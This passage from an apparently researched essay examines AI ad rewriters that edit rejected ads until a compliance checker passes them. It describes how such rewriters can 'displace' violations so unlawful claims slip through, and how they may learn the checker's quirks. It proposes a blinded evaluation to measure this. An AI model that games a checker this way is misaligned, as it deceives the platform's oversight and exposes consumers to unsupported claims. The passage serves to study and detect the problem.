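The pass rate is only an upper limit on the cure rate. A second rewriter with a pass rate of 80% and a displacement rate of 10% would cure 576 ads, or 72%, and let 64 unlawful ones through. An engineer who compared only pass rates would choose the first rewriter, which cures fewer ads and lets through almost three times as many unlawful ones.

The checker had blocked all 800 ads before the rewrite, so the first rewriter lets 171 unlawful ads reach consumers. Not all 171 can fairly be attributed to the software, because without it many advertisers would have reworded their ads by hand and might have displaced violations just as often.

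The rate also leaves out lawful ads that an edit makes unlawful, such as the exam course whose "5,000 students" became "most of our students". A platform should count those separately. It should also break down the results by product, since some unsupported claims do far more harm than others.

### The missing experiment

No one has published a displacement rate for a deployed rewriter. Researchers could measure one by randomly sampling 1,000 rejected ads from a platform's records and asking each company for its evidence file as it stood when the ad was due to run.

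Some companies would refuse, and those without evidence would have the most reason to. Statistical adjustment is unlikely to correct the resulting bias. In simulations by Tigre and Souto where the chance of a response depended on the missing answer, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. Researchers running this check should therefore report how many companies refused, and calculate the rate twice, first assuming all the missing ads were lawful and then assuming none were.

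Each ad would need four versions: the original, the rewriter's edit, the advertiser's own edit, and one with the flagged claim deleted. Advertising lawyers would judge the versions against the evidence file without knowing who or what had produced them. No lawyer would see two versions of the same ad. The set would also include some ads that the checker had never rejected, so that the lawyers could not assume every ad had a problem.

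The lawyers should not see the checker's findings either. One of Anoki's reviewers judged the same 60 ads twice. With the judge model's findings on screen, the reviewer marked all seven script lines the model had flagged. Two weeks later, without the findings, the reviewer marked only one of the seven. Agarwaal and colleagues can't tell how much the findings helped reviewers notice real problems and how much reviewers simply followed them. Two lawyers should judge each ad independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

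Copy tests would measure the net impression. Each participant would see one version of the ad, say in their own words what it claims, and then answer specific questions. Another group would see a version without the disputed claim, a comparison that the Bristol experiment lacked. With 200 people per version, an estimate that 15% take a misleading claim from the ad would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

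The researchers would also run every rewrite through a second checker that wasn't used to train the rewriter. If 85.5% pass the original checker and only 65% pass the new one, the rewriter has probably learned some of the first checker's quirks. The second checker should be trained on different reviewers' decisions, or it may share the first one's mistakes. Only the lawyers' verdicts would count toward the displacement rate.

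With 684 passing ads and a displacement rate of 25%, the margin of error would be about three points, which is small enough to tell whether the rewriter does much worse than advertisers editing by hand. If it does no worse, the case against these tools is much weaker, because the process they replace is equally flawed.

Tencent could also test whether the half-point reward for keeping an ad's message encourages displacement, since its engineers have already trained versions with and without the reward. If it does, the version trained with it should have a higher rate of displaced violations.

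### Cost, confidentiality and a cheap first filter

Checking evidence for every ad would be expensive. Reviews at Anoki took a median of 4.1 minutes with the model's findings on screen, or about $1.40 at $20 an hour, and reviewers only compared the ad with the product's own data. Lawyers cost far more. For copy tests, Arbel cites a 2004 estimate of $65,000 for a single federal survey. An online test of one ad would probably cost much less, but still too much for a small company's $200 campaign.

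Software can reduce the number of ads people have to review. At Anoki's pace, reviewing 100,000 ads would take more than 6,800 hours. If software could match all but 3,000 of them to claims that someone had already approved, people could review the rest in 205 hours.

Wording checks are a reasonable first step because they need no documents. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes such a check at the bank Capital One. Software selects the 50 most relevant of 460 requirements, and a small language model then checks the text against each of those 50. For example, an ad for a bank account with a temporary fee waiver must give the date when the fee begins. Without consulting records, a model can detect a missing date but can't check whether a stated date is correct.

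The filter can do harm if the platform treats every ad that passes as cleared. "Firms skin in four weeks" contains no banned word and omits no standard disclosure, so a filter that forwards only suspicious wording would not send it for an evidence check. The filter should forward any ad with an objective claim that could matter to buyers, even if its wording is not suspicious, and put the riskiest products first. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) similarly uses models to help decide what people should review first on health insurers' web pages.

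Companies also have good reasons to keep their evidence private. A trial report may reveal a formula or an unreleased product, and the platform that receives it also sells advertising to the company's competitors. The check could instead run on the company's own computers, much as Claim Advisor runs on a secure internal server. The platform would then receive only the claim, the date of the supporting document and the verdict.

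The platform would then have to trust a verdict from a company that wants its ad approved. Random audits by outside lawyers, bound by confidentiality, would make cheating riskier. Before the ad runs, the company could also give the platform a cryptographic fingerprint of each document, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters the file. If the FTC later asked for the evidence, the fingerprint would show that the company already had that exact document when it made the claim. An expert would still have to read the document to decide whether the trial was sound.
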